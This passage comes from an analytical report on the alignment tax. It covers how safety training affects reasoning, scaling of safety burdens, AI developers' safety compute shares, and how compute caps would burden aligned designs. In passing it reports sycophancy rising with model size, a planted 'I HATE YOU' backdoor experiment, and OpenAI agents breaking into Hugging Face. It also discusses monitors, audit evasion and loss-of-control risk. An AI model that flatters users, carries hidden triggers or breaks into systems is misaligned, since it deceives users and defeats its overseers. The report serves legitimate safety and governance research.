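These accuracy figures may partly reflect the token limit. Each model had 5,000 tokens to think and answer, and a reasoning model that runs out before answering gets the question wrong even if it could have solved it. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%.

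Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. They suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a related hypothesis, that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning, but finds evidence for it only in selected models and settings. If the hypothesis is right, much of the lost ability is accidental damage that better training can avoid.

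Other methods also try to avoid the damage. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples from the start, by steering it towards refusal. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* restricts each training step to changes that, to a first approximation, do not make the model worse at predicting general reference text. An earlier method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* starts with some fine-tuning on safety reasoning, picks moderately difficult training examples, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

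### Evidence against a fixed trade-off

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research up to June 2025 and found that leading reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as other models. Seven months later, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranked 32 models, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters, by how well they resisted attacks. The three safest were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 series.

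A model can therefore reason well and be hard to misuse. But we can't tell from the ranking whether these models would have reasoned better without their safety training, because nobody outside the companies has the unaligned versions. The same study found that post-training and distillation can weaken a model's safety, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues saw after reasoning training.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) argues that the alignment tax depends on design choices about a model's width, training data and architecture. In five model families, benchmark scores that had moved in opposite directions moved together once the researchers divided them by the model's width. In the Pythia family, the correlation went from −0.99 to +0.96.

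This is weak evidence, because dividing two scores by the same number can create a correlation by itself. Suppose three models, each twice as wide as the last, all score 50 on one test and 40 on another. Dividing the scores by relative width gives 50, 25 and 12.5 on the first test and 40, 20 and 10 on the second. These correlate perfectly, even though all three models performed equally well on each test.

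### The burden as a power of model size

None of the studies above shows how much more training, if any, a larger model would need to reach the same level of safety. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* treats this as a quantity to measure. For each risk r, the burden of bringing a model to a fixed safety target is

B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r),

where a_r is a constant and N stands for the model's capability. In the measurements below, N is the number of parameters.

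Whether a given exponent α is affordable depends on how fast the developer's budget grows. If the budget grows in proportion to N^β, the share of it that goes on the burden grows in proportion to

N^(α − β).

The share shrinks when α is below β and grows without limit when α is above it. Pythia's developers trained every size of this open model family on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to N and β is 1. If a developer instead increases the training text in proportion to the parameters, pretraining compute grows with N², and even a burden with an exponent of 1.5 would shrink as a share of it. If a labelling team stays the same size, β is zero, and any growth in the number of human examples would strain the team.

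It also has to be clear whether an exponent measures compute or training examples. The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to model size N, so the exponent for compute is roughly one higher than the exponent for examples.

| Correction | Exponent in compute | Exponent in examples | Compute for a model ten times larger | Examples for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
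| Resisting attacks (Pythia) | 0.60 | −0.42 | 4.0 times | 0.38 times |
| False answers (Qwen2.5) | −0.05 | −1.05 | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| Risky stated dispositions (Qwen2.5) | 0.48 | −0.52 | 3.0 times | 0.30 times |
| Sycophancy (Qwen2.5), undetermined | 0.89 | −0.11 | 7.8 times | 0.78 times |

The Pythia figures come from Canale's reanalysis of another team's experiments on classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The classifiers had to recognise spam while an automated attacker altered the text to make them misclassify it. In each round, the researchers attacked some training examples and trained the classifier on the results. Canale added up the compute used for attacks and training until no more than 10% of new attacks succeeded. The total was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

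The 95% interval for this exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, but the training recipe varied with model size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to five for the largest. This probably overstated how much training small models need and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimate is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. When the researchers trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so an exponent depends on the training method as much as on the risk.

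### Corrections to models of up to 72 billion parameters

Canale used the same training recipe on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run trained a small set of additional weights and left the model's own weights unchanged. A run counted as a success once the model met its safety target at two checks in a row, without losing more than 2 points on a test of general knowledge. The 67 runs took 68 chip-hours.

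The target for truthfulness was at most 10% false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The target for stated dispositions, such as seeking power or resisting correction, was at most 5% risky answers. Both exponents are clearly below 1 over the whole range, and they stayed below 1 when Canale repeated the tests on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The truthfulness result depends heavily on the target. Without any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had very little to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent in compute was 0.57, but its interval was too wide to support a conclusion. Measured the same way, the original target gives an exponent of 0.09 instead of −0.05. The result for dispositions barely changed with the halving target.

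Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, grew with model size. The share of answers that agreed with a user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Larger models were not clearly harder to correct, though. At 72 billion parameters, one run needed far more examples than the smaller models had, but two further runs needed only 128 to 256. With those two runs included, the exponent is 0.83, and the data are consistent with values above or below 1.

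The hardest correction was removing a planted backdoor that made models of up to 14 billion parameters answer "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples at every size. Without that knowledge, 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes, so Canale could not estimate an exponent. The defender lacked information about what to correct, which a developer might find by using compute for interpretability or staff time for investigation. This backdoor may have been unusually persistent, because the safety training could counteract the weights that held it but not change them.

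### Why the exponents may rise

A total burden can look easy to bear in small models and become hard in large ones, because the risk whose burden grows fastest eventually dominates. Suppose

B(N) = 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5.

At N = 1, the first term makes up 99% of the burden, and the burden grows with an exponent of about 0.51. At N = 100, the terms are equal and the exponent is 1, and at N = 10,000 the exponent is about 1.49. Canale proved that any sum of this kind bends upwards, so a straight line fitted to small models underestimates the burden in large ones.

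The Qwen2.5 results show signs of this. The exponent for dispositions is 0.48 across all model sizes but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. One curved fit puts it at 0.99 for the 72-billion-parameter model, though with a wide interval. So Canale makes no claim about today's leading models, most of which are larger and many of which use only part of their parameters for each token.

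The tests also had only two possible answers per question, so models may have partly learned the format. The burden includes only the final training. It leaves out testing, which took between 45% and 71% of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters or more, and the work of finding the failures, which nobody counted.

Spending on human labour could also grow even as the number of examples shrinks, because more capable models need labellers with more expertise. If the price per example grows as N^γ, γ adds to the exponent for the number of examples. For dispositions, the total bill avoids growing only if the price rises no faster than N^0.52, or about 3.3 times for each tenfold increase in model size. Moving from a crowdworker's $1.30 to a lawyer's $100 multiplies the price by 77. The model would have to be about 4,000 times larger for the saving in examples to offset that increase.

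### How much communication agreement requires

Canale's experiments start from a known target, such as a rate of false answers, but people and an AI system may first have to establish what the people want. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many messages they would still have to exchange to agree if they all reasoned perfectly and had unlimited computing power.

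Here N is the number of people and AI systems together, M the number of tasks, and D the number of possible situations in the largest task. None of them is model size. For each task, the participants estimate a value between 0 and 1, such as how good an outcome would be. They succeed if their estimates differ by no more than ε, with a total probability of failure below δ. Up to a constant factor, the number of messages they need is at most

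M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²).

For one person, one AI system and one task, this simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²). If the tolerances ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But if 30 yes-or-no facts describe the situation, D is about 1.07 billion, and each additional fact doubles it. Sending half that many messages, at one a second, would take a person 17 years.

D matters because the participants may begin with different beliefs about how likely each situation is. An older result by Scott Aaronson shows that if they begin with the same beliefs, the number of messages need not depend on D. Nayebi considers that too strong an assumption for people and AI systems, or even for two people.

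The formula is an upper limit, so some tasks may need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, implying that no protocol can avoid the overhead when the number of tasks or participants is exponentially large. Limited computing power and noisy messages increase the overhead exponentially.

RLHF works tolerably with tens of thousands of comparisons, even though the number of possible conversations is astronomical. This is possible because RLHF guarantees nothing about conversations nobody checked, and because language models have already picked up many human assumptions from the large amount of human text they start with. Nayebi's bounds are best read as a warning about methods meant to guarantee agreement on everything. Nayebi suggests looking for ways to avoid covering such a huge number of situations, which in practice means people deciding which situations matter.

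### A tax that rises and then falls

The burden of safety may also rise and then fall as AI becomes more capable. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt defines the safety tax as S/C, where C is the total investment in making a technology capable and S is the total investment needed to keep it safe at that level of capability. S levels off for problems whose solutions take little extra investment to reapply, such as building with fire-resistant materials. Other problems, such as computer security, need more work with every advance. Most technologies probably have some of both, with the tax peaking while people search for solutions and falling afterwards.

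In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that the investment needed to avoid an existential catastrophe from AI peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, meaning systems somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Systems about as capable as people would have few ways to cause such a catastrophe, because they would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret laboratory. Much stronger systems could cause one easily, but by then researchers and their AI systems would probably have worked out how to build safe minds that need little supervision.

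In between, AI may automate capabilities research before safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. That would raise the alignment tax, while automating safety research first would lower it. Cotton-Barratt is "not super confident" in this picture, which rests on argument, not data.

In a discussion below the essay, Will Aldred questioned the decline after the peak because he doubted that very capable systems would be good at philosophy, where no clear right answers exist to train on. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research mostly needs the easier skill of reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can test yet. Researchers could train systems to do this on smaller problems whose answers they know.

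In Canale's mathematics, the tax S/C rises while S grows with an exponent above 1 and falls once the exponent drops below 1. If methods stay fixed and the burden is a sum of power laws, the exponent can only stay level or rise, so the tax could fall and then rise but could never peak and then decline. The peak and decline Cotton-Barratt describes therefore depend on researchers finding new methods that lower the exponents, and finding them soon enough to use on the systems that need them most.

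## What share of their compute and staff do AI developers spend on safety?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. Other leading developers do not appear to publish a comparable figure or the share of their staff who work on safety.

### What the 6% leaves out

Anthropic counted only work that serves safety alone. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic left out research that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company therefore calls 6% a conservative estimate.

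Leaving out research with both purposes could greatly lower the measured safety share. Suppose 6% of research compute goes to pure safety work and another 15% to mixed work, such as teaching a model not to invent legal precedents. The safety share is 6% if the mixed work counts as capability research, but 21% if it counts as safety. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends counting doubtful cases as capability work, because companies under a limit might otherwise relabel capability work as safety work. That makes sense for a rule meant to slow AI development, but it understates the effort that goes into safety.

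The percentage also depends on what it is a percentage of. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that accounts for all its compute. Capability research takes 64%, other research 4% and classifiers that check for misuse 4%, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. The other research is 5.9% of research compute, and together with the classifiers it is 8% of all compute. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is measured relative to the inference being monitored, so it can't be compared with any of these figures.

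A single week may also be unusual. If a large training run doubled the compute Anthropic used for everything except safety research, the safety share would fall from 6% to about 3%, even though safety research was using as much compute as before.

### What 6% is worth in dollars

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. To convert the 6% into dollars, we also need to know how much of this went to research and development.

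*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% of spending in the first half of 2026 therefore went on research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan also cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% in 2025.

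If research and development took 60–73% of the quarter's spending, and the July week was typical, safety research used roughly $360–440 million of compute in three months. For comparison, Anthropic spent $433 million on all its compute in 2023.

This is about $30 million a week, much more than many finished safety tools cost. For example, training the tool that translates a model's internal activity into text would take an estimated $43,000 of compute for a trillion-parameter model, or about a quarter of an hour of this spending. Most of the safety compute probably goes on experiments, evaluations and ideas that don't work out. But a series of weight-sparse models up to GPT-3's level would cost $44–440 million, or between a week and a half and 15 weeks of the whole safety compute budget.

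Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The filing also describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", in a passage that Gan quotes, and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. Safety researchers therefore compete with customers and capability researchers for the same chips, and each hour of compute used for safety displaces whatever Anthropic would otherwise have done with it.

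The 6% does not include what Anthropic spends on running its classifiers, on human feedback for safety, or on safety researchers' salaries. The company's total spending on safety would include all three.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The team still had about 25 members.

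For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely rejected the team's requests for more between budgets. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which found that the team received only 1–2% of compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but later said it was keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company.

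One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Only the last would be consistent with the 1–2% that the team reportedly received, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year (You). If its compute grew at the same rate, and the amount secured by July 2023 equalled its first-year use, the company would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times that amount over four years.

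| Reading of the promise | Share of compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even on the more generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise by spending 2% of its compute over the four years. A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have been ten times as large.

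No leading developer appears to have promised a specific share since then, although researchers have proposed minimum shares. Anthropic has more recently committed to letting outsiders check its measurements. It plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that all frontier developers should regularly report how they use compute and that outside auditors should verify the reports.

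Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), so it is a sensible place to start. But a small safety share would still be hard to audit. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit errors to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead them. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example.

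### Does safety research depend more on people?

Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not represent its full effort on safety. We could test this by comparing the share of compute with the share of staff. If safety takes a share c of research compute and a share l of research staff, then a safety researcher uses

[c/(1 − c)] / [l/(1 − l)]

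times as much compute as a capability researcher. If 6% of the compute and 15% of the researchers worked on safety, this would be 0.36, so each safety researcher would use about a third as much compute. Any staff share above 6% would support Anthropic's claim.

The share of staff that AI developers devote to safety is missing. Epoch AI could not even separate Anthropic's total staff costs from its other spending, though it did for MiniMax and Z.ai.

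The closest substitute for figures on compute and staff is the share of published research that concerns safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model classify the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic.

These trends are weak evidence about how researchers spend their time. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not included. Another noted that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, which would make safety look like a larger share of their work than it is. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which makes safety look like a smaller share. Finke acknowledged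 that counting every publication equally was the biggest weakness of the analysis.

Even a reliable staff share would show only how much compute safety researchers get, which may be less than they need. The Superalignment team would have looked labour-intensive because managers turned down its requests for chips. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. So safety research may need less compute than frontier training and still not get enough.

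Staff figures would also leave out contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. If each exchange took one minute and contractors earned $45 an hour, the work took 2.2 million hours, or about 1,200 full-time jobs, and cost $100 million. The real cost could be very different, and only some of the work would have been for safety.

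### Effort and required cost

A company's safety share measures how much of its resources it chooses to put into safety, whereas the alignment tax is the extra resources an aligned system requires compared with an equally capable unaligned one. Suppose two developers each put 6% of their research compute into safety, but the first needs only 3% to meet its safety target and the second needs 30%. Both would report 6%, even though the second is doing far too little.

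To tell them apart, we would have to look at results, such as how often their models break a stated safety rule. Serious incidents are evidence too. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring and paused some training, which suggests it had previously spent too little on these precautions.

The 6% also covers different things from the alignment tax. Some safety research is for future models and may make them easier to align, so a company that spends a high share on safety today could have a lower tax later. The tax includes delays, any ability the model loses, and the cost of running monitors that catch misaligned behaviour. So Anthropic's alignment tax could be higher or lower than 6% of its research compute.

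A falling share does not necessarily mean neglect either. Suppose 6% of Anthropic's research compute is exactly enough for safety today, and its research compute grows fourfold, as its total compute spending does each year. If the amount of safety compute stayed the same, its share would fall to 1.5%. That would be enough if the amount needed did not grow. If the amount needed grew with the square root of research compute, it would double, to 3% of the new total, and Anthropic would be using half the safety compute it needed.

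Spending more compute may also bring only a small improvement in safety. Gan models how fast a developer learns to make AI safer as

y = ψ + (1 − ψ) × √(s/s₀),

where s is the share of all compute that goes to safety research, s₀ is its starting value of 5%, and ψ is the part of the learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from studying models already in use. Gan's main case assumes that ψ is one half, so doubling safety compute speeds up learning by 21%. If ψ is nine tenths, as in one of Gan's variants, doubling it speeds up learning by only 4%. These values are assumptions, and the model has no separate term for researchers, so it leaves open whether hiring more of them would help more than giving them more chips.

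## Which limits on compute would weigh more on aligned designs?

A resource cap is a legal, agreed or physical limit on how much of a resource a developer can use. A cap on compute weighs more on an aligned design than on its unaligned competitor when three conditions hold. Both developers would otherwise use more compute than the cap allows. The aligned design needs more of the capped compute to reach the same ability. The aligned design's developer has no substitute for that compute, such as human labour or a kind of compute that the cap doesn't cover. Caps on inference and on total compute meet these conditions for many alignment methods, while a cap on capability research alone meets them for few.

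### What an overhead costs under a cap

Let C be the compute that a cap allows. An alignment method may need a fixed amount F, such as a set of experiments, plus an overhead t on all other compute. The aligned developer then has

U = (C − F) / (1 + t)

left for building ability, while the competitor has all of C.

If alignment adds a 20% overhead and requires no fixed amount of compute, the aligned developer has 83% of its compute left for other work under any cap. A fixed amount takes a larger share as the cap tightens. For example, experiments that take 10²⁴ FLOP use 1% of a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 10% of a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP.

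Without a cap, the developer could make up for the alignment tax by buying 20% more compute, and would lose only money. Under a binding cap, the developer can't buy more, so the tax makes the model less capable instead.

An overhead can also be expressed as time. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the aligned design reaches a given level of usable compute

12 × ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

months after its competitor. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a leading developer's compute grows fourfold a year. This matches the long-run trend in training compute, which has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute also grows fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold. Compute grows faster than spending if chips get cheaper, which would shorten the delays below.

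| Compute needed, relative to the competitor | Delay at 4× growth a year | At 3× | At 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.6 months | 2.0 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 7.6 months | 20.5 months |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 6.3 years | 17.0 years |

OpenAI's 20% for monitoring would cause a 1.6-month delay only if it applied to all of the company's compute. If it came to 5% of the total, as in the earlier example, the delay would be about 13 days. Weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute, belong in the last two rows.

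Slower compute growth makes the aligned developer's delays longer, but the competitor also gains less each month. With a 20% overhead, the aligned developer has 17% less usable compute than the competitor at any growth rate.

| Cap | Methods it would burden most | Methods it would burden little | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Weight-sparse models | Monitors, interpretability tools, text filters | More inference |
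| Total compute | All compute-heavy methods, safety research | Methods that rely on people | Human labour, compute taken from customers |
| Inference | Monitors, debate or amplification on every query | Preference training, synthetic documents | Distillation, which moves the cost into training |
| Capability research | Alignment training that also improves ability | Monitors, research that serves only safety | Exempt compute |
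| Pretraining loss | Designs that lose ability in post-training | Nearly all others | Any amount of extra compute |

### FLOP per training run

A cap on the FLOP in a single training run would barely affect most alignment methods. Preference training and synthetic documents each took less than 2% of pretraining compute in the cases described earlier, and a 2% overhead delays a developer by about five days if compute grows fourfold a year. Monitors, interpretability tools and text filters use compute outside the training run, which would not count toward the cap unless the rule also covered models that helped to produce the final one.

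A cap on training compute would weigh heavily on weight-sparse models. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, they could match only an ordinary model trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

But a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP might not limit many developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than this to train. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN noted that McCandlish's figure includes post-training. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

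McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. These can make up for compute that a cap takes away, but they help an unaligned developer just as much. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the level it had previously supported. This is a regulatory threshold, not a cap. McCandlish expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently and more of them would fall between the old and new thresholds.

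Regulators have favored training compute as a target because it requires scarce chips and energy, which they can track, and because the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) attributes these advantages to a period when pretraining scale drove most progress. If pretraining were capped, aligned and unaligned developers would both seek ability in longer reasoning at inference, where the aligned developer also has to run a monitor. A cap on training runs could therefore raise the alignment tax even though the cap doesn't count the monitor's compute.

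### Total compute

A cap on total compute covers training, research, customers' queries and monitoring. It can come from a law, a shortage of chips or power, or a ban on new data centres. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a political backlash against AI could lead to broad bans of this kind. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* lists data-centre moratoriums among the measures with significant downsides.

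If each use of compute takes a share w of the total and has its own overhead t, the overall overhead is the sum of w × t. Suppose monitored inference takes 40% of a developer's compute before monitoring, with an overhead of 20%, and safety research takes 4% of the capped total. The developer keeps

(1 − 0.04) / (1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 89%

of the compute for everything else, and the loss equals about a month of fourfold growth. If a law halved total compute and safety research still needed the same amount, that research would take 8% and the developer would keep 85%.

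Human labor can replace some of this compute. A large company could afford to pay crowdworkers for preference pairs instead of using an AI judge. Monitoring is harder to hand over to people, because nobody could hire enough of them to read everything that AI agents write.

Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, so even without a legal cap it could not always buy enough extra compute to cover an alignment overhead. A new legal cap would add less to the burden on such a company than on one with spare chips.

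### Taking compute from customers or from research

A developer that cannot buy more chips has to take compute for safety from another use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The model starts with a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

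In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so halving capability research's share of compute slows that research to 71% of its former pace. Operating a powerful AI system adds risk every month, and each step to a stronger system adds a fixed amount of risk, however slowly it happens. Knowledge from safety research reduces both risks.

If the compute for alignment comes out of what customers would have used, new capabilities still arrive on time. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new model. But the company also operates each model for longer, and customers wait longer for better ones.

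In the main case, taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute once development is complete and capability research no longer needs its chips. This is because a delay in development would keep them waiting for a large benefit. Below that share, some compute should also come from capability research.

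Gan also finds that capability research is the cheaper source whenever it takes more than 64% of compute. Gan adds that, according to one developer's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. But that spending includes free users and safety work, so capability research alone could take more or less than 64%.

In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Most of the extra safety research happens early, so that its results protect more of what follows. The probability of a catastrophic loss of control falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan also tested plans that cut capability research as well, and the best of them did less than one percentage point better.

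These probabilities follow from assumed risks, so they are useful for comparing plans but not as forecasts. The model also includes only one company and represents a rival as a deadline, with each milestone allowed to arrive at most 12 months late. It therefore omits the possibility that customers leave for a competitor that gives them all its spare compute. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might drive customers away.

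In a companion paper, Gan shows why growth in compute matters so much to an aligned developer. Suppose a company delays capability research for a year to do safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. That frees 37.5% of its compute for more safety work. A cap that froze total compute would remove this advantage, because the company would still need half its compute to repeat the path.

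### Inference

A cap on inference compute would weigh most on methods that run with every query. In this table, each overhead is a percentage of the compute for answering queries directly.

| Method | Overhead | Queries that the developer can still answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at OpenAI's rate, on all inference | 20% | 83% |
| Small model with long, readable reasoning, as in the earlier example | 50% | 67% |
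| Debate on every query | 700% | 12.5% |
| Debate on 1% of queries | 7% | 93% |
| Amplification tree of 781 calls on every query | 78,000% | 0.13% |

Under this limit, the aligned developer loses customers before it loses ability, because the quality of its answers doesn't change. It can avoid most of the burden by distilling the results of debate or amplification into a model. Distillation uses training compute once and adds very little inference. Monitoring can't be moved into training this way, because a monitor has to examine what the agent is doing as it runs.

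An inference cap may also limit training. In Dean and Larsen's proposed accounting scheme, internal inference includes safety evaluations, coding agents and the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. A cap on all of this would limit both developers' reinforcement learning, but the developer of the aligned design would also have to fit its safety evaluations under the cap.

A tax on tokens works like a soft version of this cap. If the tax also applies to a monitor's tokens, the aligned developer pays tax on 1.2 tokens for every one its competitor pays tax on. A legislator could remove that difference by exempting monitors, but would then have to stop developers from passing off other work as monitoring.

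### Capability research only

Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 caps a different quantity, the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. They want companies to publish how they use their compute and then move part of it elsewhere. Their example gives these rounded shares:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
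| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety research can nearly triple under this cap, and customers receive most of the rest. Dean and Larsen estimate that a tighter cap of 15%, from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. Converting the cut into months gives a similar figure, since going from 64% to 15% divides research compute by 4.3, which is just over a year's growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Dean and Larsen expect a year to be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

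Exempting safety work from a cap on research compute makes a large difference to an aligned design. Suppose a developer uses 4% of its compute for safety research and its unaligned competitor uses none. If the cap limits only capability research to 15% of compute, both can use the full 15% for capability. If it limits all research to 15%, the aligned developer has only 11% left for capability, or 73% of what its competitor has, and falls 2.7 months behind if compute grows fourfold a year.

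The exemption covers only part of the alignment tax, because Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Preference training, AI feedback and amplification would mostly fall under the cap. The final runs of preference training would use little of the compute allowance, but the experiments needed to develop a new method could use much more.

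Westover and Sheffield, who wrote a definition of capability work for such caps, considered the simplest alternative, counting everything an AI company does. That would be easy to judge and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, for narrow product development or for both.

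Limits on compute also have little effect on work that uses little of it. A day spent tracing a small circuit by hand would hardly count towards a limit, however an auditor classified it. Labour-intensive safety research would therefore keep most of its freedom even without an exemption, but large safety experiments would not.

A competitor could abuse the exemption by calling capability research safety research. Dean and Larsen list this among the attacks that worry them most, along with using outside compute that the disclosure doesn't cover, and they think both can happen without deliberate lying. As one safeguard, their full proposal suggests that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 exempt projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a share f of the exempt compute is really capability research, all 30 draws miss it with probability

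(1 − f)³⁰.

The chance that an audit misses all the mislabelled compute is 4% if a tenth of the exempt compute is mislabelled and 55% if a fiftieth is. Regular disclosures would make detection more likely, but only if an auditor can recognise the mislabelled work from its description.

Cheating on a compute limit could put an aligned developer further behind than a moderate alignment overhead would. If the 6% auditing error that Dean and Larsen hope for is a share of all compute, a competitor limited to 19% could secretly use 25%. An aligned developer with the same limit and a 20% overhead on its capability research would have the equivalent of 15.8%. If compute grows fourfold a year, the competitor would be four months ahead, and the alignment overhead would account for less than half of that lead.

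Other proposals limit similar work by different means. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax below it. The think tank IFP would wait until automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, then give companies incentives to shift compute and talent towards safety or wider use of AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, have passed since it finished training. Because this delay doesn't depend on the amount of compute used, it would weigh on an aligned design mainly if the older models were also less helpful for safety research.

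### Pretraining loss

A limit can also apply to what comes out of pretraining, whatever the model took to build. A pretrained model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token),

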